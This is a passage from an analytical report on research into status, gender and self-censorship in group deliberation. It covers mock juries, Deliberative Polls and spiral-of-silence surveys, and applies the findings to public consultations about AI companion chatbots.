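Karpowitz and colleagues attribute this to whose votes the group needs under each rule. A majority can ignore a person it can outvote, but when a decision must be unanimous, the group has to hear everyone. Unanimity therefore helps whichever sex is outnumbered. It brings a lone woman close to an equal share of the speaking time, but a lone man starts from a better position and ends up with well over an equal share.

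They also fitted an equation for the gap between the average man's share of the talking and the average woman's. With W for the number of women, and U equal to 1 under the unanimous rule and 0 under majority rule, it is

gap = constant − 0.041W − 0.174U + 0.069UW

plus adjustments for the town and for one unusual group. Under majority rule, each additional woman narrows the gap by about 4 percentage points. Under the unanimous rule, each one widens it by about 3 (0.069 − 0.041). The two rules come out even at 2.5 women (0.174 ÷ 0.069), so the equation favours the unanimous rule for groups with one or two women and majority rule for those with three or four. The groups with three women don't fit well, since the actual gap there was a little smaller under the unanimous rule.

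Each condition had only six to ten groups, and the researchers used tests that looked only for gaps in men's favour, which makes such gaps easier to confirm. The combination of sex and rule matters, but the equation accounts for only about 14% of the variation in how equal the groups were.

After the discussion, each participant privately named the group's most influential member. The percentages that Karpowitz and colleagues report are easier to judge against those expected if every member were equally likely to be chosen, which follow from the number of women in each group.

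| Groups | A woman came top | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| One or two women, majority rule | 13% | 29% |
| One or two women, unanimous rule | 25% | 28% |
| Three or four women, majority rule | 73% | 71% |
| Three or four women, unanimous rule | 53% | 69% |

The expected figures are slightly low because the researchers counted ties as wins. Even so, women had roughly their fair share of influence in the same two situations where their numbers and the decision rule favoured them. No lone woman came top under majority rule. Each percentage comes from only 15 to 17 groups, so a different result in one or two groups would change it noticeably.

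The gap in speaking time persisted after the researchers controlled for each person's views on redistribution and whether she agreed with most of the group beforehand, so women were not quiet simply because others had already voiced their opinions. The researchers estimate that differences in speaking time account for 59% of the effect of numbers and rules on influence. That estimate is less certain than the other findings because they did not assign speaking time at random, and people may talk more because others already listen to them.

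Interruptions may partly explain why women lose influence in groups where they are few. In a further analysis, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found that when women were few and the majority decided, the interruptions they received were on balance negative. These women then lost influence in their own eyes and in other people's. A limit on speaking time would not prevent this, because a woman who gets her full 45 seconds can still end up feeling she has nothing useful to add.

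This evidence is not enough to recommend a unanimous rule for a panel with few women. Karpowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may press a minority to give in at the end, and they set out to measure participation and perceived influence, not whose preferences won. A rule that gets the companion user to speak could also leave her as the only person holding up a decision. A Deliberative Poll avoids this pressure because its groups do not have to agree on the proposals.

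### The same argument from a different speaker

Equality in a discussion can be defined by speaking time or, as Myers and Mendelberg (2013) mention in *Political Deliberation*, by whether a piece of information has the same influence regardless of who introduces it. A group whose members speak for equal amounts of time could still be unequal by the second definition.

Edana Beauvais (2021) compared reactions to identical arguments from a character who appeared to be a woman and one who appeared to be a man. The arguments carried less authority when they seemed to come from the woman. Because the words were the same, weaker or less confident arguments can't explain the difference. The experiment addresses part of Sanders and Fraser's challenge to deliberation, but it doesn't test their complaint about style, because both characters argued in the same way. A woman who argues from personal experience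 might lose authority both for being a woman and for how she argues.

People with less authority should also have less power to change minds, and research on juries suggests that they do. Karpowitz and others (2024) found that jurors of colour changed their opinions more often than white jurors did, and that these changes altered verdicts. Changing opinions more often does not by itself prove deference, because people who begin in a smaller faction face more opposition and may also hear more arguments that are new to them. The relevant comparison is between jurors of different races who started with the same opinion and the same amount of support.

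Leaders are easier to study, because organisers can assign them at random. In 2004, after oil was discovered off its coast, São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state in the Gulf of Guinea, held public meetings about its economic priorities. Macartan Humphreys, William Masters and Martin Sandbu (2006) helped to assign discussion leaders to these meetings by lot, and found that the leaders strongly influenced what the meetings concluded. Because the assignment was random, this result can't be explained by leaders tending to go to communities that already shared their priorities.

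This was a real consultation of ordinary citizens about a question that mattered to them, so it is harder to dismiss than a laboratory result. It also shows a risk unrelated to how participants rank one another. The moderator decides whom to call on, which remarks to pursue and when the group has agreed, so an organiser who replaces a dominant participant with a persuasive moderator may not improve the discussion.

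### When only the audience changes

Asch's students heard a majority before they answered, but people may also adjust an opinion before anyone has spoken, because they can guess how others will react. Luca Braghieri, an economist, tested this by comparing what American college students said about sensitive social and political topics in private with what they said when others would learn their answers. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2024), he reports that the answers differed, and that a listener could learn less from the public ones about what students really thought.

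Besides biasing the total, self-censorship loses information about who holds which view. Suppose that 40 of 100 students privately hold an unpopular view and 60 hold the popular one. If ten of the 40 publicly claim to hold the popular view, the count is 30 to 70. Someone who knew that a quarter of the minority was hiding its view could multiply the 30 by four-thirds to recover the correct total, but still wouldn't know which ten of the 70 didn't believe what they said.

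The corrected total might be enough for a simple vote on a proposal. But a company needs to know who holds each opinion, and why, if it wants to learn what companion users think or whether opponents of romantic roles have objections it could address by changing the product.

Listeners in Braghieri's experiment made the problem worse because they only partly allowed for the pressure on speakers. In the example, 60 of the 70 people who state the popular view are sincere, so a fully informed listener would treat such a statement as 86% likely to be sincere, while a naive listener would assume it was sincere.

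### Separate groups as a remedy

If mixed groups discourage some people from speaking, organisers could let people talk first in groups of similar people, which researchers call enclaves. The experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues offers some direct evidence for this approach. Women in all-female groups spoke for longer on average than women in mixed groups where they were the majority, while men showed no comparable increase in all-male groups. Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund (2017) found that participants with greater resources tended to be more active in discussions among like-minded people. Supporters of enclaves hope to reduce this kind of inequality.

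The standard objection is that people who agree with one another will become more extreme. In a group where eight of ten members already favour a proposal, most of the arguments will support it, and members with doubts will notice that they are outnumbered. Cornwell and Hans cite research in which discussion in homogeneous juries reinforced and even amplified members' existing biases. A company that heard from such groups might mistake the result for considered public opinion when it partly reflected how the groups were composed.

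Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) tested that objection in Finland with discussions about immigration. They sorted people by their existing attitudes and compared like-minded groups with mixed ones. Participants opposed to immigration became more tolerant even in like-minded groups. The researchers attribute the absence of polarisation to the use of facilitators and rules about listening and giving reasons. Like-minded groups therefore do not necessarily polarise, but the finding gives little reason to expect the same result in an unmoderated chat room.

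Christopher Karpowitz, Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond (2009) argued that organisers should include enclaves of disempowered people within larger civic forums. In the case they studied, participants considered a range of opinions and avoided groupthink. Because this was a single case without a comparison group, it shows that enclaves can avoid groupthink but not how often they do.

Sorting people by status carries different risks from sorting them by opinion. Ten people without degrees may disagree about everything, so grouping them together can reduce deference without narrowing the range of arguments. Polarisation is mainly a danger in groups sorted by opinion, such as ten supporters of romantic chatbots. Such a group might not even reduce deference, because it may include both the companion user and the lecturer's colleagues. Sorting by opinion also reveals participants' views, because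 anyone invited to a meeting for supporters of these chatbots learns what everyone else in the room thinks of them.

If organisers want people with different views to hear one another, an enclave can only prepare its members for a mixed discussion. Asch's subjects stayed partly independent after their ally left, which gives some reason to expect that the confidence people gain in an enclave would partly survive the move to a mixed group. A simpler alternative is to use the first questionnaire to make sure that nobody with an unusual opinion is the only person in a mixed group who holds it. This provides an ally without separating anyone from the other participants, although the ally helps only if he speaks.

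### From the laboratory to an AI consultation

Random assignment gives good grounds for saying that a unanimous group, the number of women, the decision rule and the discussion leader can each change what people say or how much they say. It supports a narrower conclusion about status itself, because some kinds of status are hard to assign. Beauvais varied a speaker's apparent sex, but Strodtbeck could only observe jurors' occupations, and education is just as hard to assign.

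The heavy reliance on students makes this worse. Asch's subjects were between 17 and 25, and the average age in Bern was under 23. Student samples don't include lecturers or people who left school at sixteen, so these experiments provide almost no evidence of how a warehouse worker reacts to an academic. Students may also worry more than other people about what their peers think, since they live and study with them. The São Tomé meetings and the mock juries drawn from jury rolls are therefore better guides to a public consultation, even though the laboratory studies are more precise.

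Most of the participants were strangers, but this is less of a problem because members of a Deliberative Poll are usually strangers too. At one of Asch's three colleges, the subjects often knew members of the majority. They made errors 33.4% of the time, compared with 43.0% and 39.3% at the other two colleges, but the differences were not statistically significant. Knowing the others may not increase conformity much, or that college's stronger emphasis on independence may have offset any added pressure from having to face friends again.

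Short experiments could overstate or understate self-censorship in longer discussions. Asch's sessions took about 20 minutes and the talks about redistribution took 25, whereas a Deliberative Poll gives people hours and new information. With more time, a nervous participant may start to speak up, or the group may settle into a pattern in which two people talk and the others stop trying. Extra rounds of line-judging can't show which is more likely, because Asch's students had no chance to get to know one another or to learn anything new about the lines.

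The topic also matters. Franzen and Mader point out that their students may seldom have thought about the political questions and might have resisted on issues closer to their identity. Like those students, many participants in a consultation on AI will have no settled view about what a chatbot should remember or refuse. The companion user does have a settled view and probably won't change it because nine strangers disagree, but she has more to lose by saying what she thinks. Pressure in a single discussion could therefore change the private opinions of people who have thought little about the question and silence the few who know it from experience.

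Karpowitz and colleagues warn that their results may depend on the topic, since people tend to regard money and politics as male subjects, and suggest that a discussion of child care could shrink or reverse the gap. Public consultations on AI cover both kinds of topic. A group might defer to a male engineer on data security and to a mother on how a chatbot should talk to children, so men and women could have equal average speaking time over the whole event even if each discussion was lopsided. The groups they studied also had no moderators, which makes them harder to compare with real forums, where moderators usually try to bring out different views without ensuring that everyone gets equal time. Online organisers can also hide names and faces, which was not possible in the face-to-face experiments.

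## Who speaks and whose views prevail in Deliberative Polls and assemblies

Most of the experimental groups talked for less than half an hour, without a moderator. A Deliberative Poll adds briefing materials, experts and a moderator, and collects participants' final answers in private. Its defenders expect these conditions to weaken the effects of status. In *Inequality is Always in the Room*, Lupia and Norton explain that this is hard because people cannot "unsee" the bodies in front of them or stop imagining where the others come from.

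Organisers use transcripts and timers to record who spoke, and questionnaires to record how opinions changed. In some polls, higher-status members talked more, but opinions moved towards their views about as often as away from them. How reassuring this result is depends on what the researchers measured.

### Who speaks

On 1 and 2 May 2021, 664 young Americans took part in a Deliberative Poll called "Shaping Our Future". They discussed electoral reform on the first day, and a proposed Civilian Climate Corps and economic inequality on the second. Most came from 35 colleges and similar institutions, so they were not representative of young Americans in general. They met online in groups of about ten, and the discussion software timed every speech.

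The average participant spoke for 208 seconds on the first day and 241 on the second. Among those who spoke, men spoke 34% longer than women of the same race and education on the first day and 54% longer on the second. White participants spoke 22% longer than others on the first day and 27% longer on the second. People with a bachelor's degree spoke 30% and 54% longer than people still studying for one.

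On the first day, participants with less education than the bachelor's students had 3.8 times the students' odds of never speaking. For a woman of colour, that means about a 6% chance of saying nothing all day if she was studying for a bachelor's degree and 19% if she had less education. But the less-educated participants who did speak used 5% more time than the students on the first day and 26% more on the second.

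The gap in silence was smaller on the second day and could have been due to chance. Perhaps the less educated had more to say about wages and wealth than about voting systems. But some of the quietest people may not have come back, since 12% of the less educated dropped out between the two days, compared with 7% of the rest.

The published percentages for speaking time look more precise than they are. The analysis put men's lead on the first day at between 33% and 36%, and this range is too narrow because it comes from treating seconds of speech as a Poisson count. A Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, which is reasonable when events are independent. Seconds of speech are not, because someone who is talking now will probably still be talking a second later. Speaking time on the first day had a mean of 208 seconds and a standard deviation of 203, so its variance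 was about 41,000, or 200 times the mean.

Allowing for that spread makes the margin of error about 13 times as large. Men's lead on the first day is then between roughly 15% and 55%, so it still holds. The 5% lead of the less-educated speakers no longer holds, and their 26% lead on the second day becomes doubtful. The figure for never speaking does not have this problem, because it comes from a separate part of the model that covers only whether a person spoke. It is still imprecise, ranging from 1.9 to 7.5 times the odds.

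Participation was more equal in older polls. Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, examined five American Deliberative Polls held between 2002 and 2005, with 1,474 participants in 99 groups. Men and women did not differ significantly in speaking time, words spoken or number of statements. In the poll on health care and education, non-white participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each and white participants for 13. However, the transcripts of three of the five polls did not identify individual speakers, so the comparisons appear to rest on the other two, and the result for income comes from only one.

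In four of Siu's five polls, participants heard each other but saw only icons on a screen, which removed some of the cues that Lupia and Norton describe, though not accents. Those polls also had human moderators trained to draw out everyone in the group, whereas "Shaping Our Future" relied on software. Either difference might explain why men talked longer in 2021 but not in the earlier polls. The participants' ages or the topics might also explain it, and nobody has varied one of these factors while holding the others constant.

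### What people say when they speak

Speaking time doesn't measure what people say. In May 2009, 348 people from across the European Union met in Brussels for EuroPolis, a Deliberative Poll on migration and climate change, with interpreters translating as they talked. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, coded 944 speeches about migration from 13 of the 25 groups. They recorded whether each participant at least once gave a thorough justification, appealed to the common good, showed respect for other people's arguments, showed respect for migrants, asked a question or told a story.

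They then estimated each person's ability to deliberate in the way that examiners estimate ability from questions of varying difficulty:

log-odds that person i meets standard j = γⱼ × (βᵢ − αⱼ)

Here βᵢ is the person's ability, αⱼ is the difficulty of the standard, and γⱼ is how sharply that standard separates able deliberators from others. Some participants did well on every standard. Working-class participants were less likely to do so, mainly because they appealed less often to the common good rather than because they failed to give reasons.

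The scoring may explain part of that gap. Gerber and colleagues gave more credit for mentioning the interests of Europe or the world than those of one's own country. A worker who described what migration had done to wages in her town could give a good reason and still score lower. Iris Marion Young's complaint that formal and general speech favours some speakers applies to scoring schemes as well as discussions.

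Siu scored only whether people gave reasons, and her results favour the less privileged. Groups with more highly educated members gave fewer reasons for their opinions, and groups with more white members made more statements with no reason at all. She suggests that people with social standing may feel less need to justify themselves, and notes that the most powerful person in a meeting often speaks least. If so, a lecturer who talks for two minutes may influence the group more than a warehouse worker who talks for four, and measuring speaking time would not show this.

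### Two measures of opinion change

Researchers can look for influence by comparing the questionnaires from before and after the event. *Deliberative Distortions*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), does this by converting every opinion to a scale from 0, fully against a proposal, to 1, fully in favour. One of its measures, homogenization, is the fall in disagreement within a group:

H = s₁ − s₂

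The standard deviation of the group's opinions is s₁ before the discussion and s₂ after it. A positive H means members' opinions ended up closer together.

The other measure is domination, the movement of a group's average opinion towards the view its advantaged members held at the start:

D = (group mean after − group mean before) × R

R is +1 if the advantaged members began above the group mean and −1 if they began below it, so D is positive whenever the group moves in their direction, up or down the scale.

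Suppose that 20 people discuss whether chatbots may play romantic partners. Ten have more education than the typical participant and ten have less.

| Opinion | More educated, before | Less educated, before | More educated, after | Less educated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (against) | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 (neutral) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.75 (in favour) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

Before the discussion, the more-educated (advantaged) members average 0.35, the less-educated members 0.65 and the whole group 0.5. Afterwards the group averages 0.4875. The advantaged members began below the group mean, so R is −1 and D = (0.4875 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.0125. The standard deviation falls from 0.1936 to 0.1672, so H is 0.0264. The group therefore shows slight homogenization (H) and slight domination (D).

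D can also be calculated by multiplying each side's movement towards the other by that side's share of the group, then subtracting the advantaged members' result from the disadvantaged members' result. In the example, each side makes up half the group. The less-educated members moved 0.05 towards the others, who moved 0.025 towards them, so D is again (0.5 × 0.05) − (0.5 × 0.025) = 0.0125.

The weighting can produce odd results. Luskin and colleagues give the example of a group in which only a fifth of the members are disadvantaged. The disadvantaged members move 0.4 towards the advantaged members, who move 0.2 towards them. Although the disadvantaged move twice as far, D is −0.08 (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.2), which indicates the opposite of domination. Luskin and colleagues accept this because they wanted to know where the whole group ended up, not which side had more influence over the other.

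D also has the same value whether the less-educated members changed their views because of the lecturer's arguments or because of his rank.

### Results from 21 polls

Luskin and colleagues applied these measures to 21 Deliberative Polls. Eleven took place in the United States, five in Britain, two across the European Union and one each in China, Australia and Bulgaria. Sixteen of the 21 were face to face. The topics ranged from crime and the monarchy to electricity supply. Altogether, 5,736 people in 372 small groups considered 139 issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs.

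Members' opinions converged in 59.5% of these group-issue pairs, but not by much. The average H was 0.013, about half the figure in the worked example, where only three of 20 people moved by one step. To test for domination, the researchers compared men with women, and people above each poll's median for education or income with those below it. They also looked at people with all three advantages.

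| Advantaged members | Pairs in which the group moved towards them | Average D | Others' average movement towards them | Their average movement towards the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 46.4% | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| Better educated | 44.7% | −0.013 | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| Higher income | 48.5% | 0.000 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| All three | 46.6% | −0.015 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

Groups moved towards their advantaged members in slightly under half of the pairs, whichever advantage was considered. The two sides moved towards each other. The advantaged members moved further for each single advantage, but people with all three moved only half as far as everyone else. The movements in the row for all three advantages are hard to reconcile with its D of −0.015. About four in five participants lacked at least one advantage, so D should be around +0.05. Luskin and colleagues note that the proportions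 varied between groups, but it is hard to see how that could explain so large a difference.

They credit three features of the method. First, participants do not have to reach a collective decision, so nobody needs to give way. Second, organisers discourage votes, shows of hands and statements of a final position during the event, and encourage people to talk about what a policy would do. If they measure opinion halfway through, they use confidential questionnaires. Third, organisers select participants and assign them to groups at random, so each group contains a range of people and opinions. These explanations are plausible, and the first fits the evidence on conformity. But all 21 polls shared the three features, so we cannot tell from the data what would have happened without any of them.

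Siu's five polls also gave results near one half. Groups moved towards the opinions of men 51.5% of the time, university graduates 54.2%, people with higher incomes 52.6% and white participants 48.4%. However, her polls add little independent support because they seem to be among the 21. Their topics and nearly all of their dates match.

In "Shaping Our Future", which took place much later, groups moved towards the views of their advantaged members in between 48.0% and 57.8% of the 460 group-issue pairs, depending on which of 11 definitions of advantage the analysis used. The figure for men was 55.4%, or 248 of 448 pairs. If the pairs were independent, chance would produce a result that far from 50%, in either direction, only about one time in 40. The pairs are not fully independent, because the same people discussed several issues, and with 11 definitions one or two may stand out by luck.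 Still, "about half" slightly understates the result for men, who talked more and whose groups moved towards their views more often than not.

Fishkin, who devised the Deliberative Poll, worked on the 21-poll study. When Siu published her study, she was deputy director of the Stanford centre that Fishkin led. Both had a stake in the method. Luskin and colleagues have made their data public, so sceptics can check the calculations.

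### Why one half is weak evidence

If people changed their answers at random between the two questionnaires, the rate would also be about one half, because their group would be as likely to move towards its advantaged members as away from them. The average D would be zero.

The rate could fall below one half even if groups moved away from the advantaged no more often than toward them, because Luskin and colleagues count a group as not dominated if its average stays exactly where it was. With an even split among the groups that moved, the rate would be 48.5% if 3% of groups did not move, and 44.7% if 11% did not. Some groups will not have moved, since each had only about 15 people and many of the questions had only five possible answers.

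Random changes would also make the two sides appear to move towards each other. Suppose that better-educated and less-educated members have the same average opinion, 0.5, but everyone answers a little carelessly. By chance, the better educated average 0.55 on the first questionnaire and the others 0.45. On the second, both averages are likely to be near 0.5. Each side seems to have moved 0.05 towards the other, although nobody has influenced anybody. This is regression to the mean, which occurs whenever researchers sort people by a noisy first measurement and then measure them again.

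People change their answers even without discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Meta's 2023 forum, people who only filled in the questionnaire twice moved away from extreme answers almost as much as those who deliberated, and their opinions also converged a little. Some of the homogenization and mutual movement in the 21 polls may therefore not be due to group discussion.

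Random changes explain only part of the shift in group opinion, though. People in the 21 polls changed their opinions by an average of 0.203 on the 0-to-1 scale. If these changes had been random and independent, they would mostly have cancelled out, and the average opinion in a group of 15 would have shifted by only about 0.05. It actually shifted by 0.092, so members of a group tended to move in the same direction. They may have influenced one another, or they may have moved together because they had all read the same briefing and heard the same experts.

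Real domination could also cancel out across issues. If groups moved towards men's views on defence and women's views on schools, D for men would be positive on one topic and negative on the other, and the average would be near zero. The share of groups that moved towards graduates' views ranged from 44.8% to 71.4% across Siu's polls. Chance may explain that range, but if the differences are real, a single average would hide them.

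D also depends on which side of the group mean the advantaged members start from, even when the difference is trivial. If men average 0.51 and women 0.49, a move upwards counts as domination and a move downwards as its opposite, though neither is much evidence of influence. Dropping the pairs with small initial differences would give a fairer test, since men and women had distinct views that could prevail in the remaining pairs.

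Some researchers have tested for influence more directly. Siu weighted each member's initial opinion by how much they later said, and checked whether others moved towards the weighted average. None of her five estimates was statistically significant, and three were in the opposite direction. The analysis in "Shaping Our Future" measured how far each participant's initial opinion was from that of the most expressive quarter of the group. That distance had a significant effect on later answers for only two of the eight proposals, and in opposite directions. Less-educated participants deferred to the expressive members on some economic proposals and moved away from them on another. These results are better evidence against routine deference than a rate near one half is, though Siu's come from only two polls.

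### Arguments that nobody makes

All of these tests start from people's private beliefs. Suppose the companion user is one of the six less-educated members at 0.75 in the worked example. She says nothing during the event and answers 0.75 again at the end, so D is 0.0125. D would be the same if she had spoken freely, persuaded no one and answered 0.75 again. Because D compares private answers, it cannot distinguish a group in which everyone spoke from one in which half the members were afraid to.

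In "Shaping Our Future", about one participant in ten never spoke on the first day, and Goyal and colleagues found that, on average, 28% of a group said nothing about a given proposal. The transcripts do not record why people stayed quiet, so self-censorship may account for only some of this silence.

The views people voiced seem to have influenced opinion. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to label 6,232 statements from the event as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). After allowing for the opinions each room started with, opinions in rooms where statements were on average one point more supportive moved 1.6 points further towards support on the questionnaire's 0-to-10 scale. Among participants who had said nothing about the proposal, the difference was still 1.2 points.

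The labels are rough. When four people labelled a sample of 40 statements, all four agreed on only 15, although the model came at least as close to the consensus as a typical person did. The link may also not be causal, because a persuasive briefing could have affected both what people said and their later answers, and the event had no comparison group. But the result for silent participants at least rules out the explanation that speakers were just repeating in the questionnaire what they had said aloud.

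The size of the link gives a rough idea of how much self-censorship might lower support. In a group of ten where four privately support romantic roles and six oppose them, one honest statement from each would average 0.8. If two supporters stay silent and a third claims to find such roles creepy, the eight remaining statements average 0.25. The drop of 0.55 corresponds to 0.9 points less support on the 0-to-10 scale (0.55 × 1.6), even if everyone answers the final questionnaire truthfully. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that what people said caused the whole shift.

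D might not detect this. If the educated members opposed romantic roles from the start, the shift would count as domination. If they had favoured such roles, it would count as movement away from their position, and a researcher might take it as a sign that the group had resisted its most privileged members.

Siu found no influence from the people who talked most, while Goyal and colleagues found a strong link between talk and opinion. These results may differ because Siu measured what talkative members believed beforehand, whereas Goyal and colleagues measured what people said. If speakers tone down or hide their views, their statements should predict other people's opinions better than their prior beliefs do. The two studies also used different polls and methods, so this is only one possible explanation, but it is a reason to analyse statements and private views separately.

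### The case for the defence

Defenders of Deliberative Polls can reasonably argue that a view can persuade even if no participant voices it, because the briefing materials and the experts cover both sides. The case for romantic roles therefore reaches every group, even if all its supporters stay silent. Siu adds that participants usually read at least some of the materials, because they know they were personally selected and regard the event as a special occasion.

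Briefing materials convey general arguments better than personal experience. A briefing can include the argument that companion chatbots may relieve loneliness, but it is less likely to describe a woman who comes home from a night shift with nobody to talk to, or what she would lose if the company changed the product. In the data of Goyal and colleagues, supportive statements were more closely linked to opinion change when speakers backed them up with examples or anecdotes, while the novelty of an idea made no detectable difference. Self-censorship about embarrassing subjects removes such examples and anecdotes from the discussion.

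The same finding also supports the defenders, because it suggests that people respond to reasons. In EuroPolis, too, participants changed their opinions more often when speakers gave well-developed justifications. The quality of the argument should hardly matter if status alone determined whose views prevailed.

Luskin and colleagues expect that when social pressure governs a discussion, members fall in behind the majority and the group becomes more extreme on whichever side it already favours. In their 21 polls, however, groups became more extreme in only 45.4% of the pairs, and on average they moved slightly towards the middle of the scale. Random changes in answers can produce a little of that movement, but they cannot hide a strong and regular push towards the extremes. A spiral of silence strong enough to shift whole groups is therefore unlikely to be common in Deliberative Polls, although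 a weaker one could easily go unnoticed.

The best safeguard against self-censorship in Deliberative Polls and assemblies is the private final questionnaire. It lets participants who were afraid to speak during the event record their views, provided they trust the organisers with their answers. It does not correct for deference, or for the effect on other participants of not hearing the views that were withheld.

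Organisers could learn how much went unsaid by comparing two records they already hold. The first questionnaire shows who favoured a proposal before the event, and the transcript shows who spoke for it. If 40% of a group favoured romantic roles in private but only one in eight statements supported them, the gap would suggest that some supporters had kept quiet, which D cannot detect. This requires transcripts that identify each speaker, and most of Siu's did not.

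### Assemblies that decide in public

The reassuring results come from Deliberative Polls and may not hold for citizens' assemblies. Assembly members usually work towards joint recommendations and may vote by show of hands along the way. Luskin and colleagues say that convergence is neither surprising nor informative when a forum's goal is consensus, and that pressure to agree may increase the influence of status. If an assembly on AI reports near-unanimous support for a rule, its organisers need to measure opinion privately before they can say how many members believe in it.

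Village assemblies in India are even less like a Deliberative Poll, as they are open public meetings where residents raise local problems in front of their neighbours and question the officials responsible. Ramya Parthasarathy, Vijayendra Rao and Nethra Palaniswamy (2019) used software to analyse transcripts of such meetings in southern India. Villagers challenged officials and demanded information, so the meetings were more than a formality. But women were less likely than men to speak, to set the topic that others discussed, and to get a relevant answer from an official.

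None of those three disadvantages would appear in a comparison of questionnaires, and the last two would not appear in speaking times either. For example, a woman may use her full turn to ask about the water supply and hear the next speaker change the subject. Reserving the council leadership for women, as some of the villages had done, made little difference to how often women in the audience spoke, but it made officials more likely to respond to them.

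## Surveys on the spiral of silence

A meeting transcript shows who stayed quiet, but not who would have spoken up in friendlier company. To find that out, pollsters have mostly asked people whether they would join an imagined conversation. More than fifty years of these surveys provide fairly good evidence that people who expect disagreement are a little more likely to keep quiet. There is much weaker evidence that their silence then spreads to others.

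### The train test

In the early 1970s, Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's polling institute asked West Germans to imagine a long train journey on which other passengers were discussing a controversial subject, and to say whether they would join in. *The Spiral of Silence* (1974) describes these surveys, which covered twelve topics, including abortion law, the death penalty and unmarried couples living together. Interviewers also asked people what their own opinion was, what they thought most West Germans believed, and which way they expected opinion to move.

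Willingness to talk varied a good deal with rank. Of nearly 10,000 people asked about one of four topics, 36% said they would have joined a conversation about it. The figure was 45% for men and 29% for women, and 47% for executives and senior civil servants and 28% for unskilled workers. It was 48% for people in the richest households and 26% for those in the poorest.

To test her theory, Noelle-Neumann looked at people who expected socialism to take hold in West Germany. In August 1972, 53% of the 229 who welcomed that prospect were willing to discuss it on a train, compared with 28% of the 388 who thought it dangerous. Those who thought it dangerous made up 63% of these respondents but only 47% of those willing to talk, so someone listening to the passengers could easily have concluded that most were in favour.

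Supporters of socialism may simply have enjoyed political argument more. Noelle-Neumann checked this by separating people who were interested in politics from those who were not.

| Would discuss socialism on the train | Expect it and welcome it | Expect it and fear it |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in politics | 67% | 43% |
| Little or no interest | 34% | 16% |

The two sides still differ by 24 percentage points in one row and 18 in the other. But interest in politics makes a bigger difference than being on the winning side, with a gap of 33 points among the supporters and 27 among the worried. Age probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the sides either, since people under 30 were only 15 points more willing to talk than people aged 60 or over.

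The theory failed on two topics. Opponents of West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw were a minority on the losing side, as were supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, yet both groups were at least as willing to talk as the majority. Noelle-Neumann suggested that a long struggle can reduce a minority to a "hard core" who no longer care what others think. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a talkative minority can be treated as an exception instead of as evidence against it.

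The train question measures how people predict they would behave among strangers. Their answers also reflect reasons for silence other than fear, since some passengers would rather read. Still, a train compartment resembles a Deliberative Poll more closely than a family dinner does, because the passengers don't know one another and will probably never meet again.

### Two people in a hundred

Other researchers have not always found the same pattern. In a survey designed to test the theory, people's readiness to speak in public was unrelated to whether they thought the majority agreed with them (Fuchs 1991, *Determinanten oeffentlicher Kommunikationsbereitschaft*).

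Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan combined 17 studies in a 1997 meta-analysis to get a better estimate than any single study could give. They found a very small but statistically significant link between feeling supported and being willing to speak. A larger meta-analysis by Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018), *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited*, combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

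The average study in that collection had about 410 participants, which gives it only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant result if the true correlation is 0.10. Some of the contradictions between studies may therefore be due to chance. Pooling the studies cannot correct for unpublished null results, so the true correlation may be somewhat lower than the pooled estimate.

A correlation of 0.10 is easier to judge as a number of people. In the earlier example of 40 A-holders and 60 B-holders, suppose everyone knows which side is larger and 50 of the 100 speak. With no correlation, 20 A-holders and 30 B-holders would speak. With a correlation of 0.10, about 18 and 32 would, so A would appear to have about 35% support instead of 40%.

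The same correlation can do more damage when few people speak. If *r* is the correlation, *p* the share of people who speak and *m* the share who hold the minority view, then

gap between the two sides' speaking rates = *r* × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*(1 − *m*)]

The table applies this formula to the same 40 A-holders and 60 B-holders.

| Correlation | People who speak | A-holders who speak | B-holders who speak | Apparent support for A |
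|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 72 | 27 | 45 | 37% |
| 0.10 | 50 | 18 | 32 | 35% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 25% |
| 0.34 | 72 | 21 | 51 | 30% |
| 0.34 | 50 | 12 | 38 | 23% |

The rows with 72 speakers match the "Shaping Our Future" poll, where an average of 28% of a group said nothing about a given proposal. In a discussion like that, an average-sized spiral of silence effect would lower a 40% minority's apparent support by about three points. In an open comment thread where 10% of people post, it could lower it by 15 points. These figures are rough, because most studies measured willingness to speak on a scale rather than counting who spoke.

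The correlation of 0.34 is the largest that Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski found. It applies to people talking with family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, meaning those they encounter in their own lives, such as rising prices. Otherwise the correlation was similar across audience sizes and study designs, and it was no weaker online than offline.

Romantic chatbots are an obtrusive issue for the companion user, though probably not for most of her group. The higher figure does not apply directly to her because the others are strangers. That figure would be more relevant if the organisers published a recording that her sister might watch, or recruited an assembly from one small town.

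### Does the silence spread?

Most of these studies questioned people only once, so they cannot show a spiral developing over time. Thurre and colleagues also cite a review of 32 such studies, which concluded that 28 had either ignored the timing of the test or chosen the wrong moment for it.

Matthes (2015), in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, used a survey that questioned the same people about unemployment three times. He estimated how each person changed over the three interviews and found that their readiness to speak changed together with their sense of public support, as the theory predicts.

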